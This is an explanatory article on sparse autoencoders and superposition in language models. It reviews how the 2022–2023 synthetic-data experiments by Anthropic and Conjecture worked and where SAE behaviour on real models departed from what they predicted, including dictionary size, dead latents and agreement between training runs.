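# What toy superposition experiments failed to predict about sparse dictionaries of language models

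## Sparse autoencoders, superposition and the reason for testing on synthetic data

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one to break that activity into parts a person can understand. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. In 2022 researchers tried it on synthetic data, which is artificial activity they had built from parts they chose, and it recovered those parts well. In 2023 several groups applied it to language models and got many interpretable results, but also some behaviours they had not expected from the earlier tests.

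### Features as directions

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector, or activation for short. The list usually has hundreds or thousands of entries, and it marks a point in a space with that many dimensions. Individual entries seldom have a clear meaning. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

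One explanation is that the meaningful units are directions in the space, which need not line up with single entries. A feature is then a property of the input, such as "this word begins with S", that the model represents as a direction. A feature with strength 2 adds twice its direction to the activation, and the activation is the sum of all such contributions. This is a hypothesis about language models, and the word "feature" is hard to define. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and did not commit to any of them.

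A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. Superposition is the representation of more features than that, by means of directions that are not orthogonal. Take a space of two dimensions and three features, with their directions spread evenly around a circle:

t₁ = (1, 0), t₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), t₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The simplest way to measure a feature's strength is to take the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction (multiply the matching entries and add the results). Because the directions overlap, each active feature also changes the measurements of the other two, an effect called interference. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can remove some of this interference.

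| Active features, each at strength 2 | Activation | Readings for t₁, t₂, t₃ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| t₁ and t₂ | (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| t₁, t₂ and t₃ | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature comes through correctly. When two are active at once, each comes through at half its true strength, and three cancel out completely. Superposition is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can learn this arrangement. They trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones in overlapping directions. A version of the network without the ReLU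 never did this.

### Why sparsity makes the features recoverable

Recovering the features from an activation is harder. Even when all three directions are known, infinitely many combinations of strengths produce the activation (1, 1.73). Strengths of 2, 2 and 0 produce it, and so do 3, 3 and 1, or 4, 4 and 2, because the three directions add up to zero. Sparsity removes the ambiguity, because only 2, 2 and 0 has at most two active features and no negative strengths.

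In a language model the directions are unknown as well. If there are three features and only one is ever active at a time, every activation lies on one of three rays from the origin, and a plot of the data would show the feature directions. Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved a general version of this in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* Suppose there are m features, at most k are active on any sample, and no two different combinations of k or fewer features produce the same activation. Then, given enough varied samples, any m directions that reproduce all the data with at most k active at a time must be the original directions, apart from their order and scale.

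The number of samples that is sufficient can be very large. One of their bounds is (k + 1) × C(m, k) samples, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of m. For 512 features with 5 active at once, this is about 1.7 trillion samples, roughly 200 times the 8 billion activations on which Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs. The bound is sufficient but not necessary, so it does not predict how much data an SAE needs in practice.

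Hillar and Sommer also assumed exact sparsity, no noise and a known value of m. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, relaxed these conditions. When the data are noisy, the error in the recovered directions is proportional to the noise. When the set of directions is too large, it still contains some or all of the originals, though the guarantee covers fewer of them as the excess grows. The size still needs an upper limit, because otherwise a solution could hold one direction for every data point and reproduce each point with a single active entry, which would reveal nothing about the features.

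Neither proof settles whether a particular training procedure will find the right directions.

### The sparse autoencoder

Finding such a set of directions is called sparse dictionary learning, and many algorithms exist for it. Bricken and colleagues tried several and chose the SAE, which they call a weak one, because it can handle billions of data points. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might extract features that the language model itself, with its simple layers, cannot access.

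An SAE has one hidden layer, and each unit in that layer is a latent. For an activation x it computes

f = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The encoder subtracts a bias c from the activation, takes the dot product with each row of the matrix W, adds a second bias b and sets negative results to zero. The resulting numbers, f, are the latent activations. The decoder multiplies each of them by that latent's decoder direction, a column of D, and adds up the results to give the reconstruction x̂. The decoder directions together form the dictionary, and its size is the number of latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, however, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) mostly used a single matrix for both encoder and decoder.

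Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

which is the squared error of the reconstruction plus λ times the L1. The L1 is the sum of the latent activations, and λ is a number that the experimenter picks to set the price of activity. A related quantity, L0, is the number of latents active on an input. L0 is what researchers would like to keep low, but it is a count that jumps in whole steps, so gradient-based training cannot follow it, and L1 serves as a substitute. The decoder directions all have length 1. Without this constraint, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, training could lower the L1 by making the directions longer and the activations smaller, with no gain in sparsity.

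In this worked example, an SAE with three latents receives the input (2, 0.4). Its encoder and decoder directions are exactly t₁, t₂ and t₃, and its biases are zero.

- The dot products are 2, −0.65 and −1.35, so after the ReLU f = (2, 0, 0).
- The reconstruction is 2 × t₁ = (2, 0), which misses the input by (0, 0.4). The squared error is 0.16.
- L0 is 1 and L1 is 2. With λ = 0.5 the loss is 0.16 + 1.00 = 1.16.

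A different encoder could reproduce this input perfectly, as 2.23 × t₁ + 0.46 × t₂, with an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 2.69. At λ = 0.5 its loss would be 1.35, which is higher than the rougher answer's. At λ = 0.1 the exact answer has the lower loss, 0.27 against 0.36. So λ determines whether the leftover 0.4 is treated as noise or as a second feature, and the input alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

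### Measuring recovery

If the true features are known, the natural check is to compare them with the dictionary. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, the work of an AI safety company in 2022, turned this into a single score, the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS):

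MMCS = (1/G) Σ_g max_j cos(F_g, D_j)

Here F_g is the direction of true feature g, G is the number of true features and D_j is the decoder direction of latent j. The MMCS is the average, over the true features, of each feature's cosine similarity with its closest latent. Features have to be matched to latents this way because training leaves the latents in no particular order. Suppose the true features lie at angles of 0°, 120° and 240° and an SAE has learned directions at 0°, 110° and 200°. The closest matches are 0°, 10° and 40° off, with cosine similarities of 1, 0.98 and 0.77, so the MMCS is 0.92.

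Adding a thousand useless latents to this dictionary could not lower the score, and Conjecture's researchers acknowledged that it does not detect redundant copies of a feature. The score also does not depend on when a latent fires, so a latent with a perfect decoder direction scores 1 even if its encoder misses half the cases where the feature is active. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a stricter version in which each latent can match only one feature, and separately tests whether the latent is active when its feature is.

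A bad dictionary can also score well above zero by chance. The four directions right, left, up and down have an MMCS of 0.91 with t₁, t₂ and t₃, although only one of the three features is among them, because every direction in a plane is within 45° of one of the four. Chance scores are lower in higher dimensions, but they can still be substantial. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu compared SAEs trained from different random starting points on a small transformer with 128-dimensional activations. Their dictionaries had an MMCS of 0.73 with one another, 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries, so random dictionaries scored about 0.30.

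### Why researchers turned to synthetic data

All these comparisons need a list of the true features, and nobody has one for a language model. The available substitutes are weak. Reconstruction error, for example, can be low even when the dictionary misses most of the true features. The dictionary of right, left, up and down reconstructs every point in the plane exactly, with at most two latents active, but contains only one of the three true features. Conjecture's researchers also got low error and poor recovery when they trained with too small an L1 penalty.

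Another substitute is to score how interpretable the latents are. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe the texts on which a latent fires, then use that description to predict how strongly the latent would fire on other texts. But *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that SAE quality metrics were broadly similar for trained transformers and for transformers with random weights. A random network still preserves some of the structure of its input text, so these metrics may well reflect real structure, but they cannot show that an SAE has found what the model learned. Bricken and colleagues searched for some time for a single measure that would serve as test loss does in ordinary machine learning, and found nothing satisfactory.

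So researchers first tested the method on data whose features they knew. They picked the feature directions, chose which features were active in each sample and summed those features' directions to make artificial activations. They then trained an SAE on only these activations and compared its dictionary with the directions they had picked. Conjecture's researchers had thought it plausible that an SAE would reconstruct the data well but miss the features, and they reported its success with "slight surprise".

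Success on synthetic data shows that ordinary training can find features when the data really are sparse sums of directions, which the uniqueness proofs leave open. A failure can be more informative, because an SAE design that fails when the features are linear directions by construction has little hope on a language model, where they may not be. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore describe their benchmark as a "controlled lower-bound test". None of the designs they tried passed cleanly. The best reached an F1 score (a measure that combines false alarms and misses, with 1 as perfect) of about 0.88 at detecting when a feature was present, compared with 0.97 for simple classifiers trained on the correct answers. They conclude that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and their training, not in the hypothesis that features are directions. That is reasonable, but they gave the SAEs 4,096 latents for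 16,384 features to mimic language models, so some of the shortfall may come from the size of the dictionary rather than its design.

Synthetic data also let an experimenter change one property at a time, such as how often two features occur together, and see how the dictionary changes.

But no result on synthetic data can establish that a language model's activations are built the same way. The experimenter has to choose how many features there are, how often each is active and how they depend on one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concede that nobody knows the right settings for a real model, and that there may be "unknown unknowns" no one has thought to include. The choice of score also matters, because a high MMCS is evidence that the dictionary contains directions close to the true ones, but not that the latents fire at the right times or with the right strength.

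### Seven surprises

In language models, SAEs departed in seven ways from what researchers had taken away from the synthetic tests:

- Researchers could not identify a true number of features to which the size of the dictionary should correspond.
- Where a small dictionary had one latent, a larger one often had several more specific latents (feature splitting).
- Latents that seemed to track a general property failed to fire on some plain instances of it (feature absorption).
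- Large numbers of latents never fired on any input (dead latents).
- Other latents fired on a large share of all inputs (dense latents).
- Latent activations came out systematically too small (shrinkage).
- Reconstructions left out enough of the original activations to damage the language model's predictions (large reconstruction errors).

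## What the synthetic data of 2022 and 2023 contained and what they showed

The best-known synthetic data came from two studies published in late 2022. In September, Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, studied how a small network stores more features than it has dimensions. In December, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture studied whether an SAE can recover features from activations that have fewer dimensions than features. Only the December experiments tested SAEs, but the September ones bear on what an SAE could find.

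### How a small network stores features

The network that Elhage and colleagues trained receives a list x of n feature strengths, squeezes it into a shorter list h of m numbers, and then tries to rebuild x from h:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction the network assigns to one feature, so h is a sum of feature directions. The bias b and the ReLU remove weak interference. An SAE does the reverse. It receives h but not x, and must infer which features produced h. Elhage and colleagues left this problem to later work, and thought it looked like "a relatively standard sparse coding (or dictionary learning) problem".

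Each feature in the data has a sparsity and an importance. Sparsity, S, is the probability that the feature is absent, in which case its strength is zero. Otherwise its strength is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1. Importance is a weight on the feature's squared error in the training loss, so errors on important features raise the loss more. One experiment had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature had 0.7 times the importance of the one before. Another had 80 features and 20 dimensions, with a factor of 0.9. As with five features in two dimensions, the network stored more features than it had dimensions only when the features were sparse. As sparsity increased, it first stored the extra features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

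The features in these basic experiments were independent, so the presence of one gave no information about the others. Elhage and colleagues considered this unrealistic. Many real features are correlated, and they wrote that studying such cases "seems essential for understanding superposition in the real world". They therefore ran further experiments with two kinds of dependence:

- In a correlated set, the features are either all active or all absent, though their strengths differ. They had in mind something like fur, ears and eyes, which tend to appear together in pictures of animals.
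- In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

The network placed correlated features at right angles to one another when it had enough dimensions, so that they did not interfere, and close together when it had too few. In one experiment it had to fit three correlated pairs into two dimensions. When the features were very sparse, it arranged all six in a hexagon with partners side by side. As they became denser, each pair gradually merged into a single direction. Anticorrelated features tended to end up pointing in opposite directions, where interference does little harm because they never occur together.

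If the network has room for only one direction for a correlated pair of features a and b, it merges them by storing their sum, (a + b)/√2, and dropping their difference. Strengths of 0.8 and 0.4 then produce the same activation as 0.6 and 0.6, so no autoencoder could tell the two cases apart. The features in the input therefore need not match the directions in the activations one to one, even when the experimenter knows all the features.

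Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected superposition to carry over, but were much less sure about the geometry. They only briefly mention features that imply other features, in a comparison with earlier research on how networks learn hierarchies.

### Conjecture's artificial activations

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge did not train a network to store features. They built the activations directly:

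1. They drew 512 feature directions at random in a space of 256 dimensions, with every direction equally likely.
2. They drew one random number per feature from a normal distribution with a random pattern of correlations, and converted each number to a value between 0 and 1.
3. They reduced these values exponentially along the list of features, to make some features much more common than others.
4. They rescaled the results into probabilities, so that on average 5 of the 512 features would be active in a sample.
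5. They decided at random, with those probabilities, whether each feature was active.
6. They gave each active feature a strength between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
7. They multiplied each active feature's direction by its strength and added up the results. They did not add any noise.

The third step produces a wide range of frequencies. *Towards a Probabilistic Disentanglement of Transformer Activations Part 2*, a 2024 post that repeated the experiment, used a decay of 0.99. If each feature is 0.99 times as common as the one before, the most common is about 170 times as common as the rarest, but it is still active in only about 5% of samples. The rarest is active in about 0.03%.

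The directions overlap only slightly. In 256 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.06 in magnitude, or 1/√256. Even the closest of a feature's 511 neighbours usually has a cosine similarity of only about 0.19, an angle of 79°. If five features are active and a researcher measures one of them with a dot product, the other four typically shift the result by about 0.07, which is small compared with the average strength of 0.5.

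In the network Elhage and colleagues studied, a feature's direction depended on which other features it occurred with. Conjecture instead drew the directions at random, independently of which features occurred together, so the SAE never had to deal with correlated features that a network had placed close together or merged.

### What the SAEs recovered

With a dictionary of 512 latents, the true number of features, the SAE recovered the feature directions when the L1 coefficient was between about 0.03 and 0.3. With a lower coefficient too many latents were active, and with a higher one too few.

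These numbers are not directly comparable with the λ in the loss given earlier. Conjecture's researchers divided the squared error by the number of dimensions and the L1 by the number of latents:

loss = (1/256) × ‖x − x̂‖² + (α/J) × ‖f‖₁

Here α is their coefficient and J is the number of latents. Multiplying everything by 256 gives the earlier form, with λ = 256α/J. For 512 latents, λ is half of α, so the successful range of λ was about 0.015 to 0.15.

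SAEs with 512 to 4,096 latents, one to eight times the number of features, recovered the features almost completely, and the MMCS fell only slowly as the dictionary grew. This was encouraging for language models, where nobody knows the number of features, because it suggested that researchers only needed to choose a large enough dictionary. However, extra latents cannot by themselves lower the MMCS, so a high score did not show what they were doing.

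Conjecture's researchers also found that larger dictionaries needed larger L1 coefficients. At least part of this was because their loss divided the L1 penalty by the number of latents. At a fixed α, a dictionary with eight times as many latents received one eighth of the penalty for the same total activity. To keep λ at 0.05, α would have to rise from 0.1 for 512 latents to 0.8 for 4,096. A reader suspected this division soon after the post appeared, and the researchers confirmed it. Sharkey later called the choice "pretty silly" because it had made good settings harder to find. The division may also explain some of the slow fall in MMCS.

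In an appendix, the researchers tried denoising autoencoders, which receive a noisy input and learn to output the clean version. These also recovered the features, usually with a very slightly lower MMCS. The features in this test were equally common and uncorrelated. Because the noise was part of the training method, the test did not show how well an SAE would work on activations that were themselves noisy.

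### Anthropic's data and the repetitions

Anthropic was working on similar methods at the time, with simpler data. Tristan Hume, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, commented under Conjecture's post that his group had only tried synthetic data "without correlations and with uniform frequency". The group measured recovery by the length of the difference between two vectors instead of by cosine similarity. It had also tried its method on small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. The true features of those networks are unknown, but researchers can view each direction as an image.

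Anthropic had studied how networks store correlated features but, according to Hume, had not yet included them in its tests of feature recovery. Conjecture's data were more demanding than Anthropic's.

In June 2023 another group repeated Conjecture's synthetic experiments and published its code, because Conjecture's was proprietary. The group reported that it had replicated Conjecture's results on the recovery of the true features, the number of dead latents and the similarity between dictionaries of different sizes. It also mentioned replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai. The recovery result therefore did not depend on one implementation. But a replication that generates its data in the same way and uses the same score relies on the same assumptions, so it cannot show whether the data resemble a language model's activations.

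*Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a post from October 2023, describes both its author's team and Anthropic as following the lead of Conjecture's experiment, though the author did not know how directly the experiment had inspired Anthropic.

*Towards a Probabilistic Disentanglement of Transformer Activations Part 2* (2024) tested the effect of correlation more directly, comparing 48 SAEs trained on data with correlated features to 48 trained on data without. Each set covered six L1 coefficients and eight dictionary sizes, from a quarter to 32 times the number of features. The overall patterns were similar. The SAEs trained on correlated features reconstructed the activations better but had a slightly lower MMCS.

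The same post includes simpler methods for comparison:

| Method | MMCS without correlation | MMCS with correlation |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| k-medoids | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Independent component analysis | 0.17 | 0.19 |

K-means and k-medoids sort the activations into groups and use a typical member of each group as a direction. The two component methods produce at most one direction per dimension, so they cannot find 512 features in 256 dimensions. Their scores are no better than chance, since 256 random directions would have an MMCS of about 0.18. None of these methods can match an SAE that recovers the features almost completely.

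### How strongly the features were correlated

Elhage and colleagues used up to 80 features even in the basic experiments described above, and ran separate experiments on correlated and anticorrelated sets. Conjecture used 512 features and tried to make them correlated. Later researchers have sometimes described the early data as if all the features were independent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, for example, cited Elhage and colleagues among others when they wrote that existing toy experiments typically used fewer than ten features, with unrealistic properties "like fully independent firings". That description fits only some of the 2022 experiments.

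The mistake is easy to make because later accounts often describe only the basic set-up. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the data in terms of sparsity and importance. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) calls the set-up "the standard theoretical model of superposition" and uses a simplified version with 100 features in 20 dimensions, where sparsity is the property that varies.

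Still, Conjecture's features were less correlated than one might assume, because the correlations applied to the probabilities in the second step of the recipe and not to the yes-or-no choices in the fifth. One reader pointed out that if you already know two features' probabilities, learning that one feature is active tells you nothing more about the other, and one of the authors agreed.

A calculation shows how weak the link is. Suppose the researchers repeated the second step for every sample, and that each feature's value u was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The strongest possible link is between two features whose values always rise and fall together. When one of them is active, the other is more likely than usual by a factor of

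E[u²] / E[u]² = (1/3) / (1/4) = 4/3

where E stands for the average. (The rescaling in the fourth step changes this slightly.) A feature that is normally active in 1% of samples would thus be active in about 1.33% of the samples that contain its partner. In the correlated sets of Elhage and colleagues, the corresponding figure is 100%.

If the researchers drew the values only once for a whole dataset, the features would be independent. Their description mentions "a single sample" from the normal distribution, which allows either reading. The 2024 replication probably contained some dependence, because a two-dimensional map of its correlated data showed distinct clusters that were absent from the uncorrelated data. But the small effect of correlation on its MMCS is weak evidence that SAEs work well on correlated features, since the recipe can hardly produce strong dependence.

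The synthetic data also had no features that implied another in only one direction. In real text, every token that is the word "short" starts with S, but most tokens that start with S are not "short". In Conjecture's data, any feature could appear without any other. In the correlated sets of Elhage and colleagues, paired features always appeared together, so neither was more general than the other.

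### Mismatches that the authors and their readers suspected

Conjecture's researchers went on to train SAEs on a language model with 31 million parameters, where they also tried three methods of estimating the number of features. The results looked quite different from those on synthetic data, and they listed possible reasons:

- Their dictionaries were too small for the language model.
- They had not trained the SAEs for long enough.
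- A real feature might correspond to a range of directions instead of a single one.
- Real activations might contain noise that no amount of training can remove.
- The activations they studied are usually positive, while their random directions had as many negative entries as positive ones.
- They had used only twice as many features as dimensions.
- They had not tried different levels of correlation, and real features might differ more in how common they are.

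The first two reasons concern the SAEs and their training, and the rest concern the data. Sharkey later wrote that he strongly suspected that the SAEs had been trained too little. The researchers had planned further experiments to find out which property was responsible, and suggested, for example, shifting each feature's direction slightly from sample to sample. They also wanted a better score than the MMCS. Others later built synthetic data with some of the missing properties, including noise and hierarchy.

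Readers of the post also raised objections. One asked why every feature had the same range of strengths, when a language model's features need not share one scale. The authors replied that there was no principled reason, and proposed making some features systematically weaker than others.

Several readers thought two features per dimension was too few. The authors accepted that real networks probably have much stronger interference, and thought this might explain much of the mismatch. But the ratio alone may matter less than they supposed. With 25,600 random directions in 256 dimensions, a feature's closest neighbour would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.26, compared with 0.19 for 512 directions. If only five features are active at once, the interference between them is the same at either ratio. A much harder problem would need more features active together, or directions that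 cluster, as well as a higher ratio.

The reader who had raised the question of scale also asked why the researchers had placed the directions by hand instead of training a network like that of Elhage and colleagues and trying to recover its features. The researchers answered that random directions in 256 dimensions are about as spread out as the ones such a network would learn, and that using them saved computation. This answer is fair for independent features of equal importance, but it doesn't account for the arrangements that Elhage and colleagues had found for correlated features. After further comments, the researchers said they were less confident in their way of generating data.

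There were also requests for checks that could have exposed a false success. One was to show the cosine similarity of every feature instead of only the average, because a middling MMCS could mean either that the SAE had found every feature roughly or that it had found half of them exactly. Another was to train an SAE on data that clearly did not contain many features, such as random points in a square, and see whether it appeared to find them anyway. The published experiments had tested only whether an SAE finds features that are present in the data.

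### The assumptions behind the recovery result

The table sets out what Conjecture's main experiments assumed, and what each assumption left untested.

| Property | In Conjecture's experiments | What this left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | Exactly 512 | Whether there is a definite number to find |
| Direction | One fixed direction per feature | Features that cover a range of directions |
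| Dependence | At most weak correlations | Strong links, and features that imply other features |
| Frequency | Some features much more common than others, but all sparse | Features that are active on a large share of inputs |
| Strength | The same range, 0 to 1, for every feature | Features on very different scales |
| Noise | None | Parts of an activation that are not made of features |
| Amount of superposition | Twice as many features as dimensions | Many features per dimension |
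| Score | Direction of the closest latent | Whether latents fire at the right times and with the right strength |

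## Looking for the true number of features

Researchers must choose the number of latents and the L1 coefficient before training an SAE, and with a language model they cannot check either choice against known features. A very large dictionary seemed safe but took more compute to train, so Conjecture's researchers wanted to know when to stop enlarging it.

They devised three tests that do not require knowing the true features, and tried them first on the synthetic data. They hoped that if some property of real activations misled one test, the others might still work. They also predicted that if the synthetic data were a good model of real activations, the plots from a language model should look similar to the synthetic ones.

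### Three tests calibrated on synthetic data

The simplest test is to count dead latents. On synthetic data, they almost never appeared when the dictionary had no more latents than the data had features, but they did appear when the dictionary was too large or the L1 coefficient too high. The largest dictionary and highest coefficient without dead latents fell within the range where recovery was best. So a researcher could enlarge the dictionary until latents began to die, and take that size as an estimate of the number of features.

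Another test, called loss stickiness, looks for flat stretches in the loss. As the researchers raised the L1 coefficient, the reconstruction error stayed roughly constant for a while and then jumped. The L1 term also had a flat stretch, then fell to zero because no latent fired. The MMCS was high where the two stretches overlapped. The researchers took the logarithm of each term, put both on a common scale and added them. The best L1 coefficient for each dictionary size then showed up as a peak, unless the dictionary was so small that any sparsity damaged its reconstructions. The researchers admitted that the right size was harder to read from this plot than the right coefficient.

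The agreement test compares dictionaries of different sizes. Its premise is that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways, but there is "only one way to be right". The researchers calculated the MMCS as before, but put the smaller dictionary in place of the true features. With 512 features, they expected the following:

| Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 256 latents | 512 latents | Lower, because the smaller one has to blend features or leave some out |
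| 512 latents | 1,024 latents | Highest, because both contain all the features |
| 1,024 latents | 2,048 latents | Lower, because the spare latents in the smaller one have no counterpart |

Suppose that in the last case 512 of the 1,024 latents match features exactly and the other 512 are dead and point in random directions. In 256 dimensions, the closest of 2,048 random directions to a given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.22 with it. The MMCS would then be about 0.61, the average of 1 and 0.22.

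The researchers reported that agreement peaked at the right size, but a reader who later wrote an explanation of the post objected that the peak in the synthetic plot was at half the true number of features. If so, the test was off by a factor of two on the data used to calibrate it.

This could happen because, as the researchers allowed, a small dictionary might learn only the most common features. It would then agree almost perfectly with a larger dictionary that also contained them, even though it had missed the rarer features. The synthetic data made this likely. If each feature is 0.99 times as common as the one before, the more common half of the 512 features accounts for about 93% of all feature activity.

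### The tests on a language model

The researchers then applied the tests to the 31-million-parameter transformer. It had six layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream, the vector that carries information between layers. They trained the SAEs on activations inside each layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. They focused on the second layer, which they considered roughly representative.

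No test gave a clear answer:

- There were no dead latents, even in the largest dictionaries. (The first layer did have some, at a size of about 10,240, and the researchers did not know why.)
- The loss had a flat region but no obvious peak.
- Agreement between dictionaries was low at every size. It was somewhat higher in one region of the plot, but the researchers could not tell whether that region ended within the sizes they had tried.

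If latents die only when there are no features left for them, the absence of dead latents means that there are more features than latents. From this, Conjecture reported "very weak, tentative evidence" of more than 100,000 features. That would be about 390 per dimension of the residual stream, compared with two in the synthetic data. This is possible because the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But Sharkey later regretted giving the figure, because many people had read too much into it despite the qualifications.

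The inference was weak because too little training or noise could also keep latents alive, and the researchers had already listed both as possible reasons for the mismatch. A reader added that an SAE can use many latents to fit noise in its training data, and asked whether the reported losses were measured on that data, which they were. Because the calibration used noiseless activations, it could not have revealed this problem.

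### A second attempt with a smaller model

In January and February 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried again, and they described their changes in a set of slides, *Minor sparse coding update*. The new synthetic data had eight features per dimension instead of two, and the features' frequencies followed a power law instead of an exponential decay. The new language model still had six layers, but its residual stream had only 16 dimensions.

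This time the plots for synthetic data and the language model looked much more alike. The researchers very tentatively estimated that the layer they studied had between 512 and 1,024 features, and suspected that severe undertraining had caused the earlier mismatch. They abandoned the loss test, partly because it made full recovery hard to distinguish from partial recovery.

Undertraining is a plausible explanation. Larger dictionaries take longer to train, and the researchers had already noted that the latents might still be changing after the loss had nearly settled. But they had changed the synthetic data and the language model at the same time, so it is unclear which change produced the closer match. The new model was also far smaller than any useful language model, so even if the estimate was right, it did not show that the tests would work at a larger scale.

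The slides describe a random sample of 31 latents, including one for the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr" and one for Greek letters. Sharkey and colleagues marked six of the 31 as definitely or possibly polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. One appeared to respond both to equations and to words about the brain. A dictionary with exactly one latent for each meaningful feature should have no polysemantic latents.

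### Elbows and bounces

Anthropic's researchers had the same problem. In his comment under Conjecture's post, Hume wrote that his group saw clear "loss elbows" on synthetic data but had found none on real data. An elbow is a bend in the graph of loss against a variable such as dictionary size. While the dictionary is too small, each extra latent can represent a missing feature, and the loss falls quickly. Once every feature has a latent, adding more helps much less and the curve flattens. Hume considered the missing elbow one of the important unsolved problems.

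Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) proposed another way to find the right dictionary size, by defining features as the simplest factorisation of the activations. A factorisation consists of a dictionary of directions and a table of how strongly each direction is active in each sample. The researchers estimated how much information it takes to write down both by sorting the numbers into a histogram with 100 bins and assigning more bits to numbers in rarer bins. If 99% of the entries are zero, a zero takes only about 0.014 bits, while any other value takes at least 6.6 bits. Sparse tables therefore take few bits. A larger dictionary takes more bits to write down, but may reduce the total by making the table sparser.

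They tested this on sparse synthetic vectors projected at random into 32 dimensions. They used a standard algorithm instead of an SAE. It alternates between finding sparse strengths for the current directions and finding better directions for those strengths. They varied the L1 coefficient and the dictionary size, and plotted the reconstruction error against the total information.

The curves "bounced" where the dictionary size matched the true number of features. No other solution had both a lower error and less information than the solutions of that size, which also had the best MMCS. Anthropic's researchers wrote that a bounce in real data would be significant evidence that there were real features to find.

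The measure did not work as a guide on a language model. Five months later, Bricken and colleagues reported that total information generally did not track either sparsity or how interpretable the latents seemed. An SAE with hundreds of latents active per token and a low error could score better than a sparser one with a higher error. Sparsity and accurate reconstruction do not conflict on noiseless synthetic data, where the right dictionary is sparse and reconstructs the data exactly. On a language model's activations, the researchers had to trade sparsity against accuracy, and the less sparse solution often scored better.

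The reconstruction error also had no elbow in networks that recognise handwritten digits. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) described earlier work on such networks, with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons. Many of the directions found were easy to interpret, and several often corresponded to different ways of drawing the same digit. But a low error required either many directions active at once or about as many directions as there were images. A dictionary that large is close to the trivial solution of one direction per data point. The researchers could not tell whether they had found true features or only clusters of similar images.

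This weakens the idea that size and undertraining explain everything, since these networks were tiny. It is not conclusive, because small networks may be unusual in other ways, as the researchers noted.

By April 2024, Anthropic's researchers were treating dictionary size as a question of how best to use compute. In a note on their Transformer Circuits Thread, they explained that the compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. Researchers can therefore look for the combination that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. This gives a sensible dictionary size without requiring a true number of features.

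### Agreement between training runs

The agreement test was based on the assumption that two dictionaries of the right size would match even if their training started from different random weights. The most direct way to check this is to train dictionaries of the same size on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on an MLP in Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They were TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest latent activations for each token and set the rest to zero, instead of using an L1 penalty.

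Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, 30% were. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia MLP, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

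Shared latents were easier to interpret on average, but some unshared latents had clear meanings too. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. A single training run can therefore miss interpretable latents that another run finds.

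Agreement rose with longer training and fell as the dictionary grew. A likely reason for the fall is that small dictionaries contain mostly common, easily found latents, as in the objection to the synthetic peak. This is more likely than the literal reading of the agreement test, which is that even the smallest dictionary was already too large. Consistent with this explanation, Paulo and Belrose found that all nine SAEs usually shared the latents that fired most often, though some latents without a counterpart also fired frequently.

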